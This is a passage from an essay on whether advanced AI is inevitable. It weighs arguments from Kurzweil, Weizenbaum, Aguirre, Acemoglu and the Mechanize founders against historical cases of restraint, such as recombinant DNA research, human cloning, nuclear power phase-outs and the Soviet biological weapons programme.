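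His point about shared knowledge is stronger for AI than it was for nanotechnology. A nanomachine can do its job without being able to spread, but an AI system is useful largely because it is general, and that generality also makes it dangerous. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, gives the example of a system that can stop an incoming nuclear attack but that somebody could also use to attack. He thinks it is very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI capability, because the idea behind general intelligence is so broad. A cap on the size of training runs would not require sorting good capabilities from bad ones, but it would prevent some of both.

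The economic argument also applies to AI, and Kurzweil has since put it more modestly. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause work on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) wrote that he hadn't signed because the criterion was too vague and because those who paused might fall far behind those who didn't. He called this a "serious coordination problem". People sometimes solve coordination problems, but he gave no sign of expecting it here. He wanted to address the signers' concerns in "a more tailored way", which sounds like fine-grained relinquishment again. The difficulty is finding an AI design that, like the machine that replicates in the wild, inspectors could easily recognise and most developers could do without.

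### What Kurzweil left unwritten

When Kurzweil was growing up, most people around him assumed that nuclear war was "almost inevitable". It never came, and he takes this as evidence that people can handle AI responsibly too. The example is a striking choice for him because it shows how wrong a widespread sense of inevitability can be. But governments did build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and held back only from using them, so the example fits his general view that the machines will arrive and that people can choose what to do with them.

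Kurzweil made the same division in the last paragraph of *Promise and Peril*. He wrote that the story of the 21st century "has not yet been written", and that we have "no choice but to work hard" at turning the new technologies to human purposes. Joy had ended his essay six months earlier with nearly the same thought, that whether we survive these technologies "is not yet decided". But Joy meant to leave open whether anyone builds the machines, while Kurzweil left open only what people would do with them. Kurzweil did soon write, however, that progress towards them would stop if economic competition ended.

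## The argument that human decisions settle the outcome

Kurzweil's opponents can happily accept his remark about economic competition, because they too think that the machines depend on things people supply and could stop supplying. Their argument has two halves, the first about the outcome and the second about responsibility:

1. Building advanced machine intelligence takes money, specialised chips, skilled staff and legal permission.
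2. Identifiable people grant or withhold each of these: investors and company directors, chipmakers, engineers, and legislators and officials.
3. Those people could act differently from how they are acting now.
4. So whether anyone builds it depends on what they decide.
5. If they decide nothing, development continues along the default path, on which each developer follows its own incentives.
6. People answer for what they knowingly allow when they could have prevented it.
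7. So they answer for the default path too.

Steps 1 to 4 contradict the inevitability claim. In the earlier notation, they imply that P(arrival given *c*) is well below 1 for at least one course *c* that people could realistically take.

Steps 1 and 2 describe frontier AI well. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter that Kurzweil declined to sign. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he estimated that the people and money going into AI already equalled a dozen Manhattan Projects, a scale of spending that someone has to approve.

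Legal permission differs from the other three because it is usually given by default. Most countries let a company train a model without a licence, so the work is usually permitted unless a legislature acts to stop it, whereas an investor has to act for the work to receive money. The argument is therefore incomplete without its second half.

Since all four ingredients are necessary, withholding any one of them would be enough. But a developer needs only one willing supplier of each. If an ingredient has *n* possible suppliers, and each would refuse with probability *r* independently of the others, then

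P(nobody supplies it) = *r*ⁿ

If each chipmaker or investor refuses independently with probability *r* = 1/2, three chipmakers would all refuse one time in eight, and twenty investors about one time in a million. Refusals therefore matter most where there are few suppliers, which for AI means chips. They also matter more when they aren't independent, since a single law can make all twenty investors refuse at once.

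Step 3 is true, but it omits the consequences of refusing. A director who cancels a project may lose the job, and a chipmaker that turns away its biggest customers will face complaints from its shareholders. They could still refuse, but if the consequences are bad enough, hardly anyone will, and Moravec could fairly ask whether refusal is realistic.

### Refusing to choose

Here, people "refuse to choose" when they have a say over an outcome, know it will happen if they do nothing, and let it happen while treating it as already settled.

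Suppose an engineer reports to a town council that its old dam may fail, and the council keeps the report off its agenda for ten years because, the members tell one another, every dam fails in the end. The council has refused to choose. It would have been ignorant if the report had never reached it, and powerless if someone else had owned the dam and no law had let the council act. If the members had compared the cost of repairs with the danger and voted to leave the dam alone, they would have made a choice, perhaps a bad one.

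These distinctions aren't always clear. Councillors who tell the engineer not to inspect the dam can't plead ignorance afterwards. Councillors who can't afford the repairs still have some power over the problem, because they could ask the national government for help.

Responsibility for an omission also depends on whose job it was to act. If a neighbour promises to water your plants and forgets, they die because the neighbour didn't water them. In a sense they also die because the prime minister didn't water them, but nobody would blame him or her. Most of the billions of people who are not stopping AI development are in the prime minister's position in this example, but ministers, regulators and company directors are in the neighbour's, because they have accepted the job of making such decisions.

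Officials can't easily plead ignorance either. As Aguirre points out, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, have all signed a statement that advanced AI poses an extinction risk. An official who thinks the warning is exaggerated is making a judgement about evidence and should be able to defend it.

A government that lets development continue by default is responsible for the outcome, but it doesn't necessarily deserve blame. It might study the warnings and decide that the benefits are worth the danger, and that decision might be right. A government that banned the work would also be responsible for the effect on the patients Kurzweil had in mind, whose treatment might come later or not at all.

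### Weizenbaum on conscience

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the classic case against belief in inevitability. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. People confided in it even when they knew it understood nothing, which disturbed him.

Weizenbaum (1976), in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, called the myth of technological, political and social inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". He thought it removed responsibility from everyone who truly believed it. This explains why the belief is attractive, but a comforting belief can be true, so Weizenbaum still needed a reason to think this one false.

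Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI laboratory who said of superintelligence that "we cannot stop at this point". The employee expected AI to rule over people permanently and didn't want that outcome, but mentioned it casually, as if it were a fact of nature. Someone who says this while working on the system is helping to bring that outcome about. The employee may have almost no power over whether superintelligence arrives, but can still choose whether to work on it.

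Weizenbaum had earlier applied his argument to giant computer networks and speech recognition in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He feared that governments and large corporations would use such systems mainly against people. He wrote that anyone who called them inevitable must either be convinced that society has already lost control of its technology or hold the "thoroughly immoral" position that "if I don't do it, someone else will."

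In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), an interview with Diana ben-Aaron for MIT's student newspaper, Weizenbaum argued that the excuse "someone else will" would also license murder, since there will be murders whether or not I commit one. This shows that the excuse can't justify an act that is wrong in itself, but not that building a speech recogniser is such an act. That example later counted against him, because by the 1990s Kurzweil's company was selling speech recognition to people who wanted to dictate letters.

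Weizenbaum included himself in his criticism. He had helped to design a computer banking system for the Bank of America, and he told ben-Aaron that its social side effects had never occurred to him because the technical problems were too much fun. He later thought that without computers the banks might have had to decentralise to cope with the growing number of cheques. He had been ignorant of such effects rather than refusing to choose. By 1985 he thought scientists could no longer use ignorance as an excuse, because anyone could see that the armed forces would adopt each new invention in computing.

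He believed that most American doctors would refuse to do research on bacteriological warfare, even if it promised useful antitoxins as a by-product, and he wished engineers were as stubborn. He may have been right about the doctors, but the Soviet Union was running its secret biological weapons programme at the time, so others were doing the research.

Weizenbaum also worried about officials who leave decisions to a computer. The American military used programs to select targets in Vietnam. In Weizenbaum's account, large teams wrote such systems over many years, and most of the programmers had left before anyone used them, so nobody fully understood how they worked. Officials thought they were still making policy, but humans were no longer responsible for what the machine produced. Once people depended on such a system, they could not change it much or abandon it. If he was right about that,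 people who decline to make decisions can eventually lose the power to make them.

Weizenbaum didn't claim that AI was impossible. As Loeb (2021) writes in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, a study of Weizenbaum as a critic, he thought people should ask whether computers ought to do certain things, not just whether they could. In his view, then, engineers can choose what they work on, and everyone else can choose which tasks to give to machines.

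### Whether to build, what to build and who controls it

Aguirre thinks people can choose whether to build advanced machine intelligence. He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. He would forbid the combination and encourage "Tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks at least one of the three. Governments would track and cap the computing that developers use to train models and to run them. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and he would build some of the limits into the chips themselves. The caps would have to fall as the number of chips needed to build AGI fell.

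In his closing chapter, *The choice before us*, Aguirre calls the idea that AGI and superintelligence are inevitable "a choice masquerading as fate". But he writes that if the race to build them continues much longer, its "inevitable winner" will be AI itself. He therefore treats their arrival as open and their effects as close to settled, which is nearly the reverse of Moravec's position. He would let humanity build superintelligence later if it learned to do so safely, but he wants the decision to be deliberate.

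The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar argument in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." In the article's opening, reprinted in his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices. He grants that powerful forces motivate those choices, but thinks people can shape the forces and have done so before. He also criticizes the effective accelerationists, a Silicon Valley movement that argues from the second law of thermodynamics that AGI is inevitable. Their argument fails for the same reason as an appeal to causal determinism, since the second law holds with or without AGI.

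Lovely concludes that no technology is inevitable, which is a stronger claim than he needs. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, and it's hard to imagine who could have stopped them all. His argument requires only that AGI be avoidable, and AGI requires much rarer equipment than farming does.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is more interested in what kind of AI companies build and who benefits from it. In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), he argues that the industry is making four choices. It pursues AGI instead of building tools for people, automates existing work instead of creating new tasks for workers, favours huge general models over specialised ones, and treats AI as a contest between countries when they could cooperate. The choices reinforce one another. If AGI is close, for example, it makes sense to race China for it.

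Acemoglu's alternative comes from J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist who in 1960 hoped that people and computers would think together as close partners. Acemoglu credits this approach with the computer mouse, hyperlinks and the internet. He thinks companies neglect it partly because they already know how to make money from automation and advertising. He also blames an ideology that machines should surpass people, which he thinks often hides a wish for those who control the machines to rule everyone else.

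Acemoglu's remedies are a tax on digital advertising, a market in which companies pay for data, and a tax system that stops favouring machines over labour. These would make AGI less likely only by steering investment elsewhere, and a company that expected enormous profits from AGI would probably pay the taxes and keep developing it. His technical case for specialised models has also weakened since 2025, as general models have improved at mathematics and programming. That doesn't affect his point that a few companies are making the decisions.

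An essay from the Hoover Institution leaves less to human decisions than the other works discussed here. It accepts the wide use of AI as a fact and holds that people will still determine its meaning through the uses they design, a position Moravec could have agreed with.

### A belief that helps to fulfil itself

Weizenbaum called the idea that technology determines its own course a "self-fulfilling dream". O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes how this belief might fulfil itself. Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own industry. Other kinds of AI then lose money and staff, and the forecast looks more plausible. On this account, the belief affects money, staff and permission, which are three of the four ingredients in step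 1, and the money buys the fourth, chips.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* emphasizes the role of government permission. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that a "veneer of inevitability" gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The excuse is that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, so restraining any of them seems pointless.

Belief alone isn't enough to produce advanced machine intelligence, and human decisions can prevent it more reliably than they can bring it about. Acemoglu recalls that in 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, promised a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The AI Now Institute describes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the American government spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI, partly out of fear of Japan. Despite belief,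 money and a rival, the programme failed to meet even its own goals.

Investors in 2026 may expect AGI because the models keep improving, in which case their belief results from progress at least as much as it drives it. The influence could easily run both ways, and O'Sullivan offers no way to measure how strong each effect is. One would have to compare the actions of similar investors or officials who differed mainly in whether they thought AGI could be stopped.

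If the belief is necessary for the machines to arrive, they aren't inevitable, because people could stop believing. Moravec's claim could still be true if the belief only makes them arrive sooner. O'Sullivan's mechanism clearly supports the conclusion that the belief speeds their arrival, but the belief is necessary only if too few people would build the machines for other reasons, such as profit in the next quarter.

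### How two executives write about the future

The most detailed study of this language, Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), analyses two essays from the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, is ten times as long (and unrelated to the essay on Kurzweil with the same title). Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording, framing and omissions present the world, on each essay separately, then looks for features they share despite their different styles.

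Barkett found four features that Amodei's and Altman's writing share. Both writers distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei, for instance, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts that human lifespans will double. Both present AI as the next stage of a long history. Altman, for example, moves from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" and sums up decades of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked". Both admit risks without changing their forecasts. And both make companies like their own seem indispensable while hardly mentioning them as businesses. Because the leaders of two competing firms with different cultures wrote so similarly, Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from the position such firms occupy.

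The quotations don't always fit Barkett's interpretation. Altman writes that the path to the Intelligence Age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will", which suggests that people's decisions matter. The most explicit passage from Amodei begins "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", but it concerns humanity's progress towards democracy and the rule of law, not the arrival of AI. The interpretation fits "deep learning worked" better, since that phrase leaves out the people who paid for the work.

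Barkett acknowledges that two essays can't show how readers respond, so the study gives no evidence that such language makes anyone less willing to regulate AI. It also has no comparison case. Perhaps executives in any expensive new industry write like this, and the industry's critics may too, since Aguirre also writes of an "inevitable winner". The essays might also be similar simply because both men sincerely believe the same thing. Barkett doesn't argue that their forecasts are wrong, and a study of rhetoric couldn't settle whether they are.

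### One engineer, one firm, one state

Suppose five firms in three countries are on course to build advanced machine intelligence within about five years. An engineer at the leading firm decides that the work is too dangerous and resigns. The firm promotes a colleague and loses a week. Next, the whole firm stops the work. Its customers and many of its staff move to the other four, and the machines are built a few months late. Finally, one of the three countries forbids the work. Its firms close or move abroad, and the machines are built a year or two late, by people with no reason to consult the country that dropped out.

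Each of them could refuse, and did, yet in each case the probability that the machines would arrive stayed close to 1. If everyone refused, the machines would never arrive. Aguirre writes that humanity can "very concretely" decide not to build its replacement, but humanity as a whole is not an agent that can make decisions. It holds no meetings and can't sign agreements, and no one person can decide for it.

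Step 4 is therefore true of the suppliers as a group but may be false of each supplier individually, and Moravec can base his argument on the latter possibility.

The engineer still has some influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would lose a year if enough senior people left, and that one resignation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that causes the delay. The expected delay from resigning is then about 53 minutes, a small gain for giving up a career. A resignation can have a larger effect if it changes what other people decide.

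In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, credits the resignation with setting off much of that month's alarm, though he doesn't share it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Days later, Amodei called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced work. The order of events doesn't prove that Coxon caused any of this, and a call for cooperation is much weaker than a pause. Still, an engineer may start an argument that a company can't ignore, even if the company can replace that engineer within a week.

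Engineers are much more powerful when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. In O'Sullivan's account, employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The board members resigned and Altman returned. The staff had helped to overturn a decision by the company's highest authority within days, which counts against the idea that the people who build AI have no power over it. But they used that power to keep their chief executive, and nobody knows whether they would have used it to stop a project.

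The board's defeat is also a reason for caution about step 2. The directors had the formal right to decide, but their decision failed because other people controlled the money and the staff. Whether someone belongs on a list of people who could stop AI therefore depends partly on who would obey them.

A firm that stops has more influence than an engineer who does, especially if it publishes its reasons, but it also gives up its place among the leading developers. Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, argues that society can't rely on a handful of companies to prevent a disaster. A state can do more if it controls something the others need. A country that designs or makes most of the world's advanced chips could slow developers abroad by refusing to sell to them, while a country that only hosts a laboratory could not. The thought experiment therefore understates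 what some states can do alone, at least until others learn to make the chips.

None of this excuses the engineer who stays because resigning would change nothing. Weizenbaum's murder example still applies if the work is wrong in itself. If the work is wrong only because of its likely results, the engineer has a better defence, particularly if a replacement would take less care. Lovely reports that people in AI laboratories reason this way. The defence is fair for someone who makes the system safer, but people at every laboratory can claim to be more careful than their rivals, and that can't be true of all of them.

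### From separate choices to a joint one

Societies have long used collective decisions to get things done when no single person's choice makes a difference. No taxpayer could build a public hospital alone, and taxpayers never all agree that they want one. A parliament votes, the vote binds those who lost, and the tax office collects from everybody. People still regard hospitals as under human control, even though each person's taxes pay for only a tiny part of one.

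Opponents of the inevitability claim can say the same about AI. Aguirre, for example, writes that people can take control of AI development "via our governments", so he at least identifies who can decide. A law that binds every firm also removes the disadvantage of stopping alone. A chipmaker that would never refuse a sale on principle may readily refuse one that is illegal.

This is a good reply to the claim that separate people can never make a joint decision, but it doesn't show that they could make this one. A parliament's authority ends at the border, so each state is in much the same position among other states as the engineer was in the firm. It can refuse to do the work, but it can't stop the work by refusing. Supporters would have to show that enough states, including every state able to build the machines, could bind themselves and check each other's compliance.

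They would also have to show that governments want to. The AI Now Institute describes the American government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler", ready to use investment, executive power and inaction to keep its companies ahead. Aguirre concedes that the main thing missing is political and social will, and expects it to come, if it comes in time, from people realising what developers are doing. That is a hope about how people will react, and the timing matters because, if Weizenbaum was right about dependence, an institution that acts after businesses, hospitals and armies have come to rely on advanced AI may have the legal power to switch the systems off but be unable to use it without doing too much harm.

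To defeat the inevitability claim, supporters only have to show that governments could build and keep such an arrangement if they made a determined attempt, not that they will probably succeed. The best evidence of whether they could is their record with other technologies that somebody badly wanted.

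## What the history of technology shows

People who think advanced machine intelligence is inevitable cite inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, since stopping any one inventor would have changed little. Their opponents cite technologies that people could have developed but didn't.

### Inventions made more than once

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought nearly identical telephone designs to the American patent office. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 such cases, including the discovery of sunspots by four astronomers in 1611 and of natural selection by Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. The technology writer Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples: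 "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The word "given" limits the claim to a world that already has railways and motors and lets people combine them.

A list of coincidences doesn't show how often independent discovery happens. The economist Clancy gathered studies that tried to measure this in *How common is independent discovery?* In structural biology, where researchers submit their protein models to a shared database before publication, more than one team had independently worked on about 2.9 percent of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists suggests a similar chance of being beaten to a result. At the American patent office, formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of patents.

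Suppose that if one researcher drops an idea, the chance that somebody else publishes it in any given year is *p*. Then

P(nobody publishes it within *n* years) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2 or 3 percent, the chance that the idea stays unpublished for twenty years is 67 or 54 percent. By this estimate, most ordinary discoveries would have stayed unpublished for at least that long if their discoverers had chosen other careers. But more people work on important ideas. The most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If *p* is 10 percent, the chance that the idea stays unpublished for twenty years falls to 12 percent. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow much the same without any particular scientist, though its branches and twigs would not.

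Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, found much more duplication among famous inventions. His *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable design, seriously tried to build one or succeeded. In 72 of those cases, more than one effort succeeded or came close. The legal scholar Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that "almost all" significant new technologies come from two or more teams at nearly the same time. Potter's figures don't support "almost all", but they suggest that an invention as widely sought as advanced AI has plenty of potential inventors.

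But Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under a patent law that rewarded the winner, and nobody had forbidden either of them to experiment. If Bell had died in 1875, Americans would probably still have had telephones within a few years, but we can't infer what would have happened if Congress had outlawed them. Simultaneous invention suggests that P(arrival given *c*) is high when *c* is one inventor's withdrawal. It is no evidence about a course on which everybody has to stop. Opponents of inevitability can therefore accept nearly all of this evidence, since they already grant that an AI company can replace an engineer who resigns.

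What people discover also depends on where they work and whom they can talk to. During the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, papers from the two sides grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years. Once the two communities could talk freely, he found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems.

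### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they draw a much larger conclusion from simultaneous invention. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone now chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

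They cite the telephone, the jet engine and the process for extracting aluminium, which Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered in 1886. They argue from these cases that invention follows quickly once the ingredients exist. They also estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that there was first enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later.

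Other inventions took much longer. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before anyone combined them, according to a history that Potter cites in (Roughly) Daily. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. These delays count against the idea that inventions arrive promptly when people need them, but not against inevitability itself, since penicillin did arrive.

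Barnett and colleagues' other main evidence comes from societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out on grids, the number zero, money, tax officials and professional armies. This comparison leaves out the differences. The Spanish also had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, while people in Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but not on carts, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them. Timing also differed greatly. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia before 3000 BC and in Mexico more than two thousand years later. Convergence with gaps that long is compatible with even the longest delay to AI that anyone has proposed.

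Opponents of the essay stress how much can depend on one person. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A different judgement might have led to nuclear war. But Petrov was deciding how to respond to missiles that both countries had already built, so his case is better evidence that a technology's effects are not fixed in advance than that people could have prevented the technology. Movable type supports a similar conclusion. It was invented in China about four centuries before Gutenberg invented it again in Europe, but it mattered much less in China, partly because Chinese has thousands of characters.

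### From past inventions to full automation

Barnett and colleagues then argue that companies will automate virtually every job:

1. When a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
2. AI that does a whole job will have such an advantage over AI that only helps a person do it. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.
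3. So somebody will build AI that does whole jobs, and rivals will have to follow.

The second premise is plausible if the AI works as well as a person and costs less. The first is harder to defend. The essay's examples of failed control are Catholic monarchies' attempts to censor the printing press, British laws against exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case, a government was trying to stop people from copying or using a technology that already existed. These cases are evidence about whether governments could contain advanced AI after a company had built it. Stopping the first builder may be easier, especially if building it takes equipment that few people have.

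Nuclear weapons are a better example, because several governments built them despite the danger and kept them despite international efforts to limit their spread. But governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, according to *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog. Barnett and colleagues could reply, correctly, that one successful programme is enough for the weapons to exist, and that the same is true of advanced machine intelligence.

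The essay also deals with two awkward cases. It argues that countries could give up nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job at a similar price, and that cloned people would take decades to give any country an advantage. Both explanations are reasonable. But if defenders of the first premise always conclude, after people give up a technology, that its advantages were too small or too slow, the premise becomes true by definition. A real test would rate a technology's advantages before anyone knew whether people would give it up.

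*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. This challenges the claim about the order in which technologies arrive, and order could matter a great deal if one of the technologies is a way to control AI. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation can delay a technology, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs speeding up what it calls inevitable. They think delay would be a mistake because full automation would bring medical cures and abundance sooner, which is an argument about what people should choose.

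### Technologies that people held back

Several researchers have collected cases against inevitability. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. One is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, covers only three cases in detail.

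The longer lists include some poor examples of restraint, in which people did not give up something they badly wanted and knew they could have. In Maas's account, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the limits of batteries are at least as good an explanation. He also includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, the American AI programme that failed to meet its goals.

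For restraint to count as evidence of human choice, the technology should have been feasible, somebody should have had a strong incentive to develop it, and the restraint should have lasted. It also matters whether anyone went ahead while others held back.

| Technology | Feasible? | Strong incentive? | Did restraint last? | Did anyone defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early recombinant DNA experiments | Yes | Yes, for science and soon for business | The pause was short; safety rules lasted but loosened | Minor breaches |
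| Human reproductive cloning | Probably | Weak | Yes, for about 30 years | Claims, but no proven birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes, with risks to the child | Moderate, with slow returns | Mostly | Yes, in China in 2018 |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Yes | Weak for airlines | Yes, since 2003 | Britain, France and the Soviet Union went ahead at first |
| Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Yes | Moderate | Yes, so far | Not within either country; others kept building |
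| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Probably | Huge for the world, weaker for any one actor | Yes, at large scale | Small releases by a start-up |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Not yet | Weak | Too early to judge | None known |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Strong for some governments | Not in the Soviet Union | Yes, on a huge scale |

Recombinant DNA research offered the strongest incentive to proceed of the civilian cases. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created a dangerous microbe. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, while ruling out some experiments. One Californian laboratory broke the American rules in 1977 by using an unapproved piece of DNA in its work on insulin. Researchers generally complied, though,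 and by 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by bacteria. Asilomar is good evidence that competitive scientists can pause and accept limits. But they gave up only a few months and a small number of experiments, and in return were allowed to do nearly everything else, so it is an example of Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

Scientists have held back from human cloning for much longer. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and researchers in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably feasible. One group claimed in 2002 to have cloned a person but never produced evidence. Barnett and colleagues argue that we can learn little from about one generation of restraint, because the advantages of human cloning would take many decades to appear. They are right that this makes cloning a weak guide to AI. But a thirty-year delay in AI would give people a long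 time to study it before building more powerful versions.

Gene editing is the best example of what happens when one party breaks a restraint that others keep. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited as embryos, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Grace observes that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Other countries did not have to follow, as Moravec's account implies they should, because three edited babies gave China no advantage they needed to match. American start-ups have since raised money for research on editing embryos, so this restraint may not last.

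Supersonic flight is weaker evidence than it seems that people can choose to stop a technology, because commercial problems also held it back. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later US regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Concorde still carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it, and its owners retired it when it no longer made commercial sense. The ban reduced its market, but it is hard to say how much demand there would have been without it. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

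### Why some restraint held

Some countries have given up nuclear power despite its value to them. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, after the Fukushima accident. AI Impacts estimates that such decisions cost a country between one and ten billion dollars a year and also lead to thousands of deaths, mainly because other power stations cause more pollution. France, which borders both countries, kept its reactors. Public opinion can therefore make a rich country forgo a valuable technology for decades, but this does little to prevent harm if one country that keeps using the technology is enough to cause it.

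AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how restraint on nuclear power reinforced itself. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. From about 1970, opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less and costs stayed high, which gave people another reason not to build. In the United States, safety rules raised construction costs about tenfold. Restrictions on selling AI could also slow its development, though probably by less, because developers can learn a lot from systems they test only in their own laboratories.

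Regulators have their own reasons for caution, since people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but seldom thank them when it goes well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, drug companies could have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, and an earlier vaccine would have saved many thousands of lives. No such trial took place until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. A company that ignored the rules would have risked its standing with doctors and perhaps its existence. Such norms can deter very large firms, but they rely on a clear line between permitted and forbidden conduct. As AI Impacts notes, it may be hard to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous AI from one that is updating a search engine.

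Scientists can also hold back a field while it is small. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might prevent between one and ten trillion dollars a year in climate damage, and would cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. A few scientists can therefore stop work worth trillions until one respected dissenter restarts it. By 2026, AI research had too many people and too much money for a taboo to work in the same way.

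The climate example also shows why a huge benefit doesn't always create a strong incentive. Everybody would share the cooler climate, so a company that paid for it couldn't easily charge them for it, whereas an AI company can charge each customer. AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptation is uncertainty over who would collect the benefits.

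Mirror-image bacteria are the most recent case and the hardest to judge. The molecules of living things come in left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to stop it spreading. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create such organisms, asked their colleagues not to make them. They thought that building one was at least a decade away. Anyone who argues that technologies are inevitable has to account for scientists who identified a danger this early and were willing to give up their own project because of it. But there was little commercial or military pressure to build mirror bacteria.

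### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a leak of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed the scale of the work, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

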